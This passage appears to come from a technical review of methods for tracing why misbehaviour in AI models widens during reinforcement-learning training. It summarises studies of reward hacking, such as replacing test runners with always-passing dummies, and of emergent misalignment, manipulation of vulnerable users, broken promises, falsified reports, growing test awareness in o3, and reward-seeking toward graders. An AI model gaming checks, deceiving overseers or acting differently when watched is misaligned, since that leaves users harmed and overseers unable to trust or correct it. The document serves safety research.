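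*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) found that the direction of the effect can depend on the environment. The researchers trained 11 chat models, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, in three environments with three seeds each. Another language model played the users and rated the answers. Half of the users were "gameable", meaning they preferred answers that pleased them immediately but harmed them later. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated these users than the others. A different language model scored the answers for this measure, so the trained models could not do well merely by satisfying the judge that had rewarded them.

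| Environment | Harmful behaviour | Correlation between model size and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | Encouraging a client's damaging habit | −0.84 |
| Action Advice | Encouraging a user to start a damaging habit | +0.81 |
| Political questions | Adopting the user's political views | +0.72 |

The figures are rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. Larger models exploited gameable users less in Therapy Talk and more in the other two environments. An investigator who had used only one environment would have drawn a confident conclusion about model size that did not hold in all three.

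To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed Action Advice step by step until it resembled Therapy Talk. Telling the model that it was a therapist removed the positive correlation. Adding an explicit description of the user as vulnerable moved the result a little further, but unreliably. The correlation came close to that in Therapy Talk only when the researchers also removed differences in writing style between the two kinds of user. A plausible explanation is that larger models respond better to an explicit warning that a user is vulnerable, but are also better at noticing from a message's tone that the user wants approval. Each step kept the earlier changes, so the measured effects depend on the order of the steps, as in walk analysis.

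Eshuijs and colleagues also tested whether the larger models' resistance in Therapy Talk came from their size or their safety training. In that environment, they trained two base models of about 7 billion parameters that had not had safety training. Both exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did, whereas chat models the same size as the base models exploited them little or not at all. This suggests that safety training protected the larger chat models in Therapy Talk, although a chat model differs from its base model in more than safety training. The researchers did not repeat the test in the other two environments.

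The study also shows why tests of the starting model can't replace retraining. Three Qwen models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, began Therapy Talk with no measurable difference in how they treated the two kinds of user. The 4-billion model showed no gap for the first half of training, but the gap then rose sharply and the model finished worse than the two smaller models in its family. The researchers scored each run by its largest gap at any point. This catches temporary problems, but it also gives noisier runs higher scores, even after smoothing the curves over ten steps.

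### Changing the data or the mix of tasks

The cleanest changed-specification comparison alters only one feature of the data. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned 1,266 school maths problems into multiple-choice questions. They trained one group of models with the correct answer in a random position, and another on the same questions and options with the correct answer always at option A. The reward for a correct answer was the same in both groups, and no training example contained an error.

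Many models from the second group chose A on new questions where the correct answer's position was random. Llama 3.1-8B did so 94% of the time and scored 31%, compared with 82% after ordinary training. Several models often worked out the right number in their written reasoning and then chose A, so they could still do the maths. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly resisted the shortcut, but Llama 3.1-8B was among the worst affected, so susceptibility did not depend on scale alone.

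The habit also spread beyond maths. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time on average, compared with 27% after training with random positions. Mishra and colleagues then asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84% of samples when that was option A and in none when it was option B. This was only one extreme prompt, but swapping the options shows that the model had learned to prefer a position, not violence. The result is both specification-side expansion and goal misgeneralisation, because a change in the data caused the new behaviour while the reward stayed correct.

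When Mishra and colleagues trained the affected models for 200 more steps with random positions, recovery varied by model and by seed, so one run would have been a poor guide to whether the remedy worked. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, correct reasoning was still followed by a wrong choice in 18% of answers on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points across three seeds.

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) instead varied how often training contained a conflict between the reward and the stated rules. In one family of tasks, an agent completes computing jobs with the help of an outside service and may send it only a limited number of requests. The limit is not enforced, and extra requests produce more genuine work, which the reward counts. Shen checked that the agent could finish each conflict task within the rules, and that breaking them could earn more reward than any permitted strategy.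 Shen counted a violation as profitable if it actually earned more than the best permitted strategy.

Shen trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on mixtures in which conflict tasks made up 25% or 100% of the total. These are the rates of profitable violations on the outside-service tasks:

| Share of conflict tasks | After equal training | At the end of the longer runs |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18.8% | 97.9% |
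| 100% | 81.3% | 95.8% |

The share of conflict tasks seems to explain almost all of the difference in violation rates after equal training, but almost none of it by the end, because the 25% mixture has reached a similar rate. Treating the share as the specification and the length of training as the optimiser gives an interaction of 95.8 − 81.3 − 97.9 + 18.8 ≈ −65 points, so either change alone was nearly enough to produce the high violation rate. The top row also shows the effect of further training under a fixed specification, with violations rising from about a fifth of attempts to nearly all of them. The exact interaction is uncertain, since the longer runs may not have ended after equal amounts of training and each rate comes from 48 attempts.

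In another comparison, Shen kept the tasks the same but subtracted one point from the reward for any attempt that broke a rule. In theory, obeying the rule is then the best strategy if the penalty exceeds the extra reward from breaking it. Profitable violations rose from 12.5% before training to 70.8% with the ordinary reward, but fell to zero with the penalty. When extra requests were permitted, the penalised model still did more useful work than the starting model. On 32 unfamiliar tasks in which the rules about evidence changed midway, it finished 89.1% of attempts without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on the ordinary reward. The effects are large, but Shen compared only one trained model per condition, so we do not know how much they would vary between seeds.

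### Changing what the training instructions say about exploitation

Instructions during training can affect how far a behaviour spreads even when the reward stays the same. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models in Anthropic's production coding environments. They first added synthetic documents to the training data so that the models would know ways to exploit the reward. As Yudelson and Ivanov summarise the result in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, models that learned to exploit the coding rewards also showed sabotage, cooperation with malicious actors and other serious misbehaviour outside those tasks. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misconduct emergent misalignment.

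One of the remedies that worked was inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions present exploiting the reward as acceptable. The idea is that a model that exploits a test against its developers' wishes may learn to defy them more generally. If the instructions permit the exploit, using it is obedient, and the model has less reason to become defiant elsewhere. A developer who kept the reward and environments fixed but rewrote these instructions would therefore still have changed the specification, possibly with a large effect on how widely the behaviour spreads.

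A good result after such training may not hold in every context. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers, so an investigator should test the model with prompts that resemble the training instructions as well as with ordinary ones.

Yudelson and Ivanov got a very different result. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding environments with exploitable rewards, using reinforcement learning alone and no documents about exploits. Both models learned to cheat reliably. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and it sometimes replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. The cheating spread to some unfamiliar environments, mostly those close to coding or with an obvious score. On the six tests of serious misbehaviour that MacDiarmid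 and colleagues had used, both models scored about zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed a test on disrupting a monitor, as it had before training.

The two researchers then reversed the inoculation. Partway through training, they added instructions that condemned reward exploitation in the strongest terms, to see whether a model that cheated anyway would become more broadly misaligned. Exploitation dropped briefly and then returned, with almost no effect on the tests of misbehaviour. This does not refute MacDiarmid and colleagues, because the models had already learned to cheat before the researchers added the instructions and never mentioned them in the transcripts, so they may have ignored them. Ordinary inoculation could not have shown a benefit in this setting, because there was almost no wider misalignment to reduce.

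The two studies used different models, environments and training methods, and only one added synthetic documents, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Yudelson and Ivanov think the documents may have taught the models to see reward exploitation as a single trait that belongs to a malicious character. They consider the choice of models a less likely explanation on its own, because both of their models became broadly misaligned after supervised training on other data. They also report that the UK's AI Security Institute, which used synthetic documents with open models including GPT-OSS, found consistent exploitation but only patchy misalignment. A changed-specification comparison could test Yudelson and Ivanov's explanation directly by adding the documents to their training and keeping everything else the same.

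### Why a fixed reward can act as a moving target

In a fixed-specification comparison the reward function never changes, but the part of it that affects training does. Reinforcement learning tries to increase

J(π) = the average of r(x, y), with situations x from the training set and answers y from the model π.

The reward function r stays the same while the model's answers y change during training. Once the coding assistant begins to rewrite deployment settings, the reward's scores for these rewrites start to affect training, although the developer may never have checked those scores. A more capable model also reaches parts of the environment that a weaker one never reached.

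Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and true rewards were usually closely correlated over the behaviour of barely trained agents. The correlation was lower for fully trained agents, though usually still high. A strong correlation at the start of training is therefore weak evidence that the proxy will remain a good guide to the true reward.

Gao and colleagues give a calculation that narrows down the cause of such a decline. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Then each extra point of proxy reward brings on average

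Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

points of true reward. If the variances are equal, half of each gain is real. The true reward grows more slowly than the proxy but never falls, so simple noise cannot explain the downward part of their curves. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those on which the proxy learned, such as unusually long ones.

A correct reward can also leave open what a model learns. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, solving the problem and choosing option A earned the same reward in every training example, so the reward could not determine which of the two the model learned. When the model was later given biology questions, no reward was in operation, and its answers depended on how its training had generalised.

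If behaviour widens while the specification is held fixed, the widening did not require a change to the specification, but the specification may still have been flawed. The investigator can check for this by having people rate outputs from several points in each run without seeing the proxy reward's scores. If the ratings and scores agree early in the run and diverge later, the frozen proxy reward has started to favour something its designers did not want.

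### From small replicas to frontier training

Few organisations can afford to retrain a frontier model several times to explain one change in behaviour, so most investigators will use a smaller copy of the training process. The studies above suggest that the copy's results may not transfer to the full-size model. For four of the nine proxies that Pan and colleagues tested, the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size, and a replica below that size would have shown no problem. Eshuijs and colleagues found that even the direction of the size effect depended on the environment, and their largest model had only 14 billion parameters. Shen suspects that more capable models would acquire subtler violations, but has not tested whether the increase grows with scale.

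A replica may also fail to discover the behaviour. Yudelson and Ivanov's models found their first exploits fairly easily, but Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to find any without synthetic documents or prompting. If the replica never tries an exploit that the original model found, training cannot reinforce it, and the same reward will appear harmless. Gao and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward, which theirs could not.

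A positive result is therefore more informative than a negative one. If a small model begins to overstep when the developer adds the April reward, but not under the March reward, the new reward can cause that behaviour under at least one training procedure. This makes it a credible explanation for the larger model's overstepping, though perhaps not the main one. If the small model never oversteps, the investigator should check whether it is able to, for example by instructing it to make the sweeping edits.

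Running the comparison at three or four model sizes is better than running it at one, because the investigator can use the smaller models to predict the result for the largest affordable model before training it, much as Gao and colleagues did with best-of-n. If that prediction fails, extending the trend to a model a hundred times larger would be unwise.

A developer with access to the original model can also take a copy from shortly before the suspected change and train short branches from it under the old and new specifications. The branches match the original model's scale and pre-training, and need far less compute than a complete run. But they show only what the change does within a few steps, and in Shen's experiment the 25% mixture looked fairly mild at that stage.

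## Checkpoint analysis: when the behaviour widened during training

Retraining measures what a new reward or a longer run can do, but each comparison requires another training run. Developers usually save checkpoints, copies of a model's weights, at intervals during the original run. An investigator can test them to find out when the behaviour widened, and then compare this with when the specification changed.

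### Plotting the behaviour over training

The investigator runs one fixed test on every checkpoint, in the same harness, and plots the rate of the behaviour against training steps. Vertical lines mark each logged change to the rewards, environments, training examples, instructions or optimiser. Optimiser changes are included because a larger learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) can also change the curve's slope.

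Suppose the coding assistant's developer saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, and overstepping rises from 3% at step 3,000 to 11% at step 3,500. A reward added at step 3,200 could be the cause, but so could anything else that changed between those two checkpoints. Small samples can also produce jumps by chance. With 100 attempts per checkpoint and a true rate of 10%, the difference between neighbouring checkpoints has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points.

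If a reward applies only under some condition, the investigator runs the test with and without that condition. For example, if the developer rewards finished projects only in exercises labelled "project", the test should contain the same requests with and without the label. The resulting curves often fit one of four patterns:

| Pattern | Likely interpretation | Rival explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
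| A jump at a logged change | The change to the specification widened the behaviour | The task mix changed at the same time | Train a branch from the previous checkpoint without the logged change |
| A gradual rise with no logged change | More training pursued the same specification more widely | The task mix drifted, or later checkpoints recognised the test | Record which tasks training actually used, and test on recordings of real work |
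| A rise with and without the rewarded condition | The behaviour generalised from one condition to the other | Another reward, active in both, favours the behaviour | Train a branch without the conditional reward |
| A rise only after a new training stage | The new stage taught the behaviour | The model became able to carry out an old tendency | Count attempts as well as successes |

OpenAI's creature words fit the third row.

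The task mix can change during training without anyone editing it. Suppose training begins with 900 easy exercises and 100 hard ones, and the software drops each exercise once the model always solves it. After the software has dropped 750 easy exercises, the hard ones make up 40% of the mix instead of 10%. If sweeping repairs earn more reward in hard exercises, overstepping will rise gradually with no logged change. The environments changed because the optimiser was succeeding, so the investigator has to record the tasks used in training as well as those the developer supplied.

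Greater capability can be just as misleading. The assistant may have tried to edit deployment settings since early in training but typed the command wrongly each time. When later training with command-line tools corrects the mistake, the edits start to succeed and the behaviour looks new. Failed attempts in earlier checkpoints would show that the tendency was already there.

A new stage can also uncover behaviour that an earlier stage had suppressed. The discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes OpenAI researchers who saw models reason more about the reward process when given further capabilities training after safety training. The researchers had not studied this in depth. A commenter suggested that capabilities training creates a drive towards reward, which safety training then removes or merely masks. If safety training only masks the drive, an increase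 after the next stage would be an old disposition returning.

A saturated test hides changes because a behaviour that already occurs in nearly every attempt can't become much more common. A rise from 95% to 98% looks trivial on a plot, but it multiplies the odds by the same factor as a rise from 50% to 72%. The investigator can plot log-odds or, preferably, add situations in which the early rate was low.

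### When later checkpoints recognise the test

OpenAI documented growing test awareness in its reasoning model o3 during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training contained no alignment environments. Metagaming, the researchers' term for reasoning about grading or oversight outside a scenario's story, rose on both alignment and capability tests.

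In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase. Incentives mattered more than reasoning length. In a quiz, several measures of test awareness rose over training when the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, but they did not rise significantly when a low score would block it.

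A model that becomes more aware of oversight doesn't necessarily behave better. In one test, the model gave survey answers in private and then had to hand a copy to a safety board, which could deny it upgrades. Its reasoning about oversight increased over training, but its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated and ended close to where it had started. An investigator therefore can't correct a curve for awareness by assuming it always lowers the rate. Training against covert actions cut them from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3, but OpenAI has warned that greater situational awareness may have contributed to the fall.

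The model's vocabulary also changed. Late checkpoints used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" more often, and increasingly used them to refer to oversight outside the scenario. A search for a fixed list of words such as "grader" would have missed some of this change. OpenAI's researchers found the new terms only after extensive manual reading.

Written reasoning became an even less certain guide after safety training. In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% in the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

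### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduced a measurement of reward-seeking that does not rely on written reasoning. The work was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The grader is whatever scores the model's output: a reward model in training, an automatic marker in a test, or a monitor in deployment.

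A model that serves its users behaves the same as one that serves its grader, as long as the grader rewards what users want. To tell them apart, the researchers change what the model believes about the grader and check whether its behaviour changes to match. They avoid stating the new belief in the prompt because the model might disbelieve it or treat it as a test. In one example, a model stated that it would side with users because graders would reward that.

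The method is called Contrastive Synthetic Document Finetuning, and it has four steps:

1. The researchers write two fictional worlds. In one, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python), while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. In the other world, the preferences are reversed.
2. A language model expands each authority's preference into about 4,600 articles, memos, textbooks and other documents. These describe what the authority wants but never show an AI model acting on it, so a change in behaviour can't be simple imitation.
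3. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the checkpoint on the first world and another copy on the second.
4. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses list comprehensions.

If G is the grader, D the other authority, f a feature of the output and g its opposite, the gap is

gap = R(G→f, D→g) − R(G→g, D→f),

where R is the share of outputs with feature f and the arrows show what each authority prefers. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader more than the other authority, and a negative gap means the reverse. The researchers usually replace each R with its log-odds, ln[R/(1−R)], so that rates near 0% or 100% do not hide a change.

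The researchers added the second authority because describing only one authority's preference at a time had failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and began to use them. Similarly, a model aiming to serve users might infer their preferences from the grader's. Giving the two authorities conflicting preferences prevents that inference.

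### The gap over o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from the capabilities training of o3. They used three coding style choices (list comprehensions, quotation marks and error handling) and every pairing of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law). This took 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoint against all three other authorities. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

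The forum post *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* argues that the documents' general influence cannot explain the rise, because then the gap would have grown for every pairing. This argument is weaker than it seems, because the gaps that did not involve the grader were close to zero. A stronger response to all documents could enlarge the grader's gap while barely changing the others.

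Other checks test this possibility more directly. Every checkpoint could recall the documents' claims accurately when asked, but later checkpoints mentioned them more often while working. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the claims correctly. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pairing with the grader. But on ten of the tests, this filter kept no more than 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, and on several it kept none. The gap also grew when they compared answers with similar lengths of reasoning, and when they used plain percentages instead of log-odds.

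The average conceals a good deal of variation. These are the estimated probabilities that the gap was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one:

| Test | Grader against users | Grader against OpenAI's leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python exercises | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Coding with a promise to a supervisor | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.17 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
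| Programming exercises with tools | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Average of all 14 tests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The programming exercises with tools are probably the closest of these to a coding assistant's daily work, and the evidence for a rise on them is weak. The probabilities account only for the limited number of answers, not for variation between fine-tuning runs. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates were all between 82% and 86%. That is reassuring, though any two of the five document sets shared more than 80% of their contents.

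### Honesty that depends on the grader

Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In this scenario the model can finish a coding task only with a restricted editing tool. To get the necessary permission, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set claimed the reverse. The models broke the promise at these rates:

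| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points, or from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. In a second test, where the model could falsify reports to a regulator, the gap was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

This table has the same form as the two-by-two comparison of specifications and optimisers. The documents change the specification, and the columns show the model before and after the extra reinforcement learning. The interaction is 87 − 40 − 9 + 24 = 62 points, so the same documents had a much larger effect after the extra training. An investigator who tested them only on the early checkpoint would have thought them fairly harmless.

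Only the documents about honesty changed the late checkpoint's behaviour. It broke the promise about as often before reading the documents about finishing the task as it did afterwards, so those documents did not make it dishonest. At the early checkpoint, both sets reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. The researchers suspect that so much text about promises made honesty more prominent in general. This is another reason to compare the two copies with each other instead of with the untouched checkpoint.

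### Checks on models with known dispositions

A gap is only useful if it reflects what a model is trying to satisfy. To check this, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the method correctly identified the authority each version was trained to please. For list comprehensions, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points in favour of the grader over users.

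The version trained to please users did less well, and on the other three sets of tests it still leaned slightly towards the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and training moved the gap towards users on all four sets. So a change in the gap appears to be a better guide than its sign. This supports using the method on successive checkpoints, but makes a single measurement of one model harder to interpret.

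Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provided a more independent check. It had trained two models on coding tasks with exploitable tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On short Python exercises, the average gap in the grader's favour for list comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15. This fits Redwood's earlier impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more strongly. The documents never mentioned the exploits, so the models' greater response to the documents suggests that training taught something broader than the exploits themselves.

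The o3 results come from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and describe checkpoints without safety training rather than the model OpenAI released. An authority outside the test, such as OpenAI's published Model Spec, might influence the model more than the grader does. Fine-tuning could also have changed the copies in ways unrelated to the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked, so a gap of zero in a new model could mean either that it ignores its grader or that the documents failed. They found no clear cases of models doubting the implanted claims, but one researcher expects that fake documents may stop working on more capable models.

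### Whether exploiting a reward means seeking it

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning produces models that want reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued that it usually would not. His argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which make a model's rewarded outputs more likely. The reward arrives after the model has acted, and training then strengthens whatever computations led to the action. If a coding model skips a difficult test and scores well, training makes it more likely to skip tests. This can happen without the model valuing reward or even having a concept of it.

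Turner has since applied the argument to language models that cheat on coding tasks. Writing the expected answers directly into a program is an unintended way to pass its tests, but it does not show that the model is trying to increase the reward itself. A model that writes about getting more reward may only mean that it wants to do well. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a reply to the 2022 essay, accepts Turner's claims as true and important but would narrow them. The researchers in its title are the people who train the models, and they do aim at reward.

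*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes exploiting a reward from seeking it, since a model could learn to skip difficult tests as a narrow habit without reasoning about rewards. But such a habit would not make the model change its quotation marks after reading that graders prefer single ones. The checkpoint results therefore address whether behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader. In late o3 checkpoints it often did, and more so than at the start of the run.

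The results do not settle whether the model values reward for its own sake, the possibility Turner mainly disputed. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Turner defines a reward optimiser more strictly, as an agent that reliably chooses reward when it must choose between reward and completing the task.

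One result comes close to meeting that definition. When the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise in 91% of runs, giving up the only way to finish the task. But this was one scenario, and the choice the grader supposedly rewarded was also the honest one. Across other tests that put the grader in conflict with someone else, two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader often but not reliably, in about 40% of attempts.

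Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models learn the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins. Training can then strengthen reasoning about reward whenever that reasoning happens to help.

### What it means to pursue a fixed target

In pursuit-side expansion, the training procedure optimises the reward function, but the trained model may be pursuing something else. The o3 results suggest that a model's target can shift during training, since the late checkpoint followed its grader much more closely than the early one. So even if every reward and environment stayed the same, it would be wrong to say that the model pursued one target harder throughout.

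A model with a fixed target can also behave in opposite ways. A model that aims to do whatever its grader rewards will break a promise when it believes the grader wants finished work and keep it when it believes the grader wants honesty. New training text about how companies grade their models could therefore widen a behaviour without any change to a reward. This would be specification-side expansion, even if nobody meant the text to affect the model's behaviour.

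The model may not be pursuing exactly the grader's approval either. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that if reward-seeking is plausible, so are several similar motivations, and that their risks differ. A classic reward-seeker pursues a high reward on its current task. A model with a similar motivation might respond to the documents in much the same way, so a large gap narrows down the model's aim but doesn't identify it exactly.

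If the gap rises from one checkpoint to the next, the model's disposition has changed, but the cause could be longer training on the same tasks or a change in the tasks. In the discussion of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a commenter suggested that clear grading cues in the training environments, such as unit tests, might strengthen a concept of graders that the model already had from pre-training. If the share of tasks with such cues grew during the run, part of the rise would be due to changed specifications.

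*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* gives a related explanation in its discussion. Capabilities training nearly always asks the model to complete a task and rarely includes the borderline cases that safety training adds, so the model may have learned to finish whatever task it is given. That could explain why the late checkpoint broke its promise so often before it read any documents, but not why the documents about an honest grader reduced the rate to 9%.

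A developer could separate the effect of the environments from that of longer training by continuing training from the early checkpoint with the task mix frozen, then measuring the gap again with two freshly fine-tuned copies. If the gap grew as much as in the original run, the growth did not require a change in the environments. Højmark and colleagues urge developers to audit checkpoints for reward-seeking during training, when they can still record the tasks in use and save the checkpoints needed for this comparison.

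## Tracing a behaviour to training stages and training examples

Checkpoints may show that overstepping rose between steps 3,000 and 3,500, but the model learned from thousands of examples in that interval. An investigator can estimate by calculation which training stage or examples were responsible, then test the estimate with leave-out retraining, which trains the model again without the suspected material.

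### The stage-effect score

Zhang and colleagues write the potential-outcomes effect of a training stage S in terms of the model's weights as

τ = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ₋S),

where θ stands for the final weights and θ₋S for the weights that the same training would have produced without the updates in S. The function γ measures the behaviour on an input x. If γ is the log-probability that the coding assistant edits the deployment settings, a positive score means that the stage made the edit more likely.

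The calculation has three steps:

1. During training, the developer records the weights, the gradients (the directions in which the examples push the weights) and the optimiser's settings. Immediately after an update, the difference between making it and skipping it is the update itself.
2. The investigator carries this difference forward. Later updates would have started from slightly different weights, so each of them shrinks, enlarges or turns the difference. Zhang and colleagues approximate this by multiplying the difference by a matrix at every later step.
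3. The investigator multiplies what remains at the end by the sensitivity of γ to each weight, and adds up the results for all the updates in the stage.

With a single weight and the simplest training rule, each later training step multiplies the difference by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the loss. If η = 0.1 and h = 2, the factor is 0.8, and only 11% of the difference remains after ten training steps. If h = −2, the factor is 1.2, and the difference grows to about six times its original size over the same ten steps. The first two steps of the tracing procedure do not depend on the behaviour, so the investigator can reuse their results for other behaviours.

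A stage's score is a sum over its updates, so the score for two stages together is always the sum of their separate scores. The method therefore cannot detect interactions between stages. If two stages interact, even accurate separate scores will not add up to their joint effect.

Skipping a stage removes both its material and its training steps. If the April release added 1,000 steps with a new reward, the score measures the combined effect of the new reward and the extra steps. To estimate the effect of the reward alone, the investigator has to compare the release with a model trained for the same 1,000 extra steps under the old reward.

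### How well the score predicts retraining

In a simple check, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits without any 4s, then inserted one 4 at step 30. That update received the highest score for recognising 4s. They also divided training into three stages with different data, retrained the models without each stage in turn, and compared the estimated effects with the real ones. These are the correlations across test items:

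| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising blonde hair in photographs | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Recognising toxic comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Recognising enlarged hearts in X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

A high correlation means the method correctly identifies which items a stage affected more or less. Its estimates of the size of those effects can still be wrong, so an investigator who wants to know whether the rate of overstepping would have been 5% or 15% needs a retraining run.

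The scores were also useful for choosing which training stages to skip. The hair-colour model had partly learned to rely on gender, which correlates with blonde hair in the photographs. Zhang and colleagues scored ten stages for their contribution to this reliance. Skipping the two highest-scoring stages lowered the log-likelihood of the gender label by 0.113, while skipping the lowest-scoring stage raised it by 0.086.

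The approximation works only while the real and hypothetical training runs stay close together. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error is at most

½ L D² e^(2ηΛ(K − s)),

where D is the total size of the stage's updates, s its first step, K the end of training and Λ a measure of how unstable the training is. L depends mainly on how quickly the curvature of the loss changes. Doubling the size of the updates quadruples this limit, and an early start raises it exponentially. The hair-colour results fit this pattern, since the estimates improved from the first stage to the last. In the X-ray experiment, however, the last stage had the lowest correlation, so a late stage is not always easy to estimate.

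The method also works less well when the harmful material is spread thinly. When the researchers planted poisoned images in an image classifier's training data, the scores clearly identified the poisoned batches if each batch was either clean or poisoned, but not if every batch contained some of both. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the method can work for much larger models. The largest language model in their speed tests had 410 million parameters, and training adjusted fewer than 800,000 added weights. They also warn against treating a score as proof of individual fault, because a stage reflects many earlier decisions about data, labels and infrastructure.

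### Probe-based attribution

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) searched for the individual training examples behind a behaviour in OLMo 2, an open language model whose developer published its training data and intermediate checkpoints. One stage of its training used 378,341 preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, an accepted answer and a rejected answer. After this stage, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a 50-word limit. The previous checkpoint almost always refused, with or without the added instruction.

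The method compares activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text:

1. The investigator collects prompts to which the old checkpoint responds harmlessly and the new one harmfully. Xiao and Aranguri used 150.
2. The old checkpoint processes both answers to each prompt. The investigator averages its activations over each answer, in one layer of the network, and subtracts the old answer's average from the new answer's. The mean of these differences is the probe, a direction that represents the change in behaviour.
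3. For every training pair, the investigator subtracts the rejected answer's average activations from the accepted answer's in the same way.
4. The investigator ranks the pairs by the cosine of the angle between each pair's direction and the probe. A cosine of 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction.
5. To test the ranking, the investigator removes the highest-ranked pairs, or swaps their accepted and rejected answers, and retrains from the old checkpoint.

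Without any change to the data, the retrained model gave harmful answers in 7.63% of attempts. Xiao and Aranguri compared their probe with a ranking by gradients, a ranking by a language model that judged toxicity, and a random choice:

| Ranking | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 1.66% |
| Gradients | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
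| Toxicity judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 3.73% |
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 4.96% |

The probe did best with 30,000 pairs, but gradients and the toxicity judge were better at finding the worst 3,000. Swapping the probe's 30,000 pairs reduced harmful answers by 5.97 points, but swapping 30,000 random pairs reduced them by 2.67, so nearly half of the larger fall might have followed any swap of that size. Removing the probe's 30,000 pairs lowered the rate by 4.77 points, against only 0.96 for random pairs, so the removal results are better evidence that the probe chose the right pairs.

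In many of the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused it. The developer had collected answers from 20 language models and graded them with GPT-4o, one of the 20. When Xiao and Aranguri removed all the pairs involving the four models most over-represented near the top of the probe's ranking, the rate of harmful answers fell to 2.33%. A variant that compared each pair with the 150 separate directions produced a slightly different set of four models, and removing their pairs reduced the rate to 1.17%.

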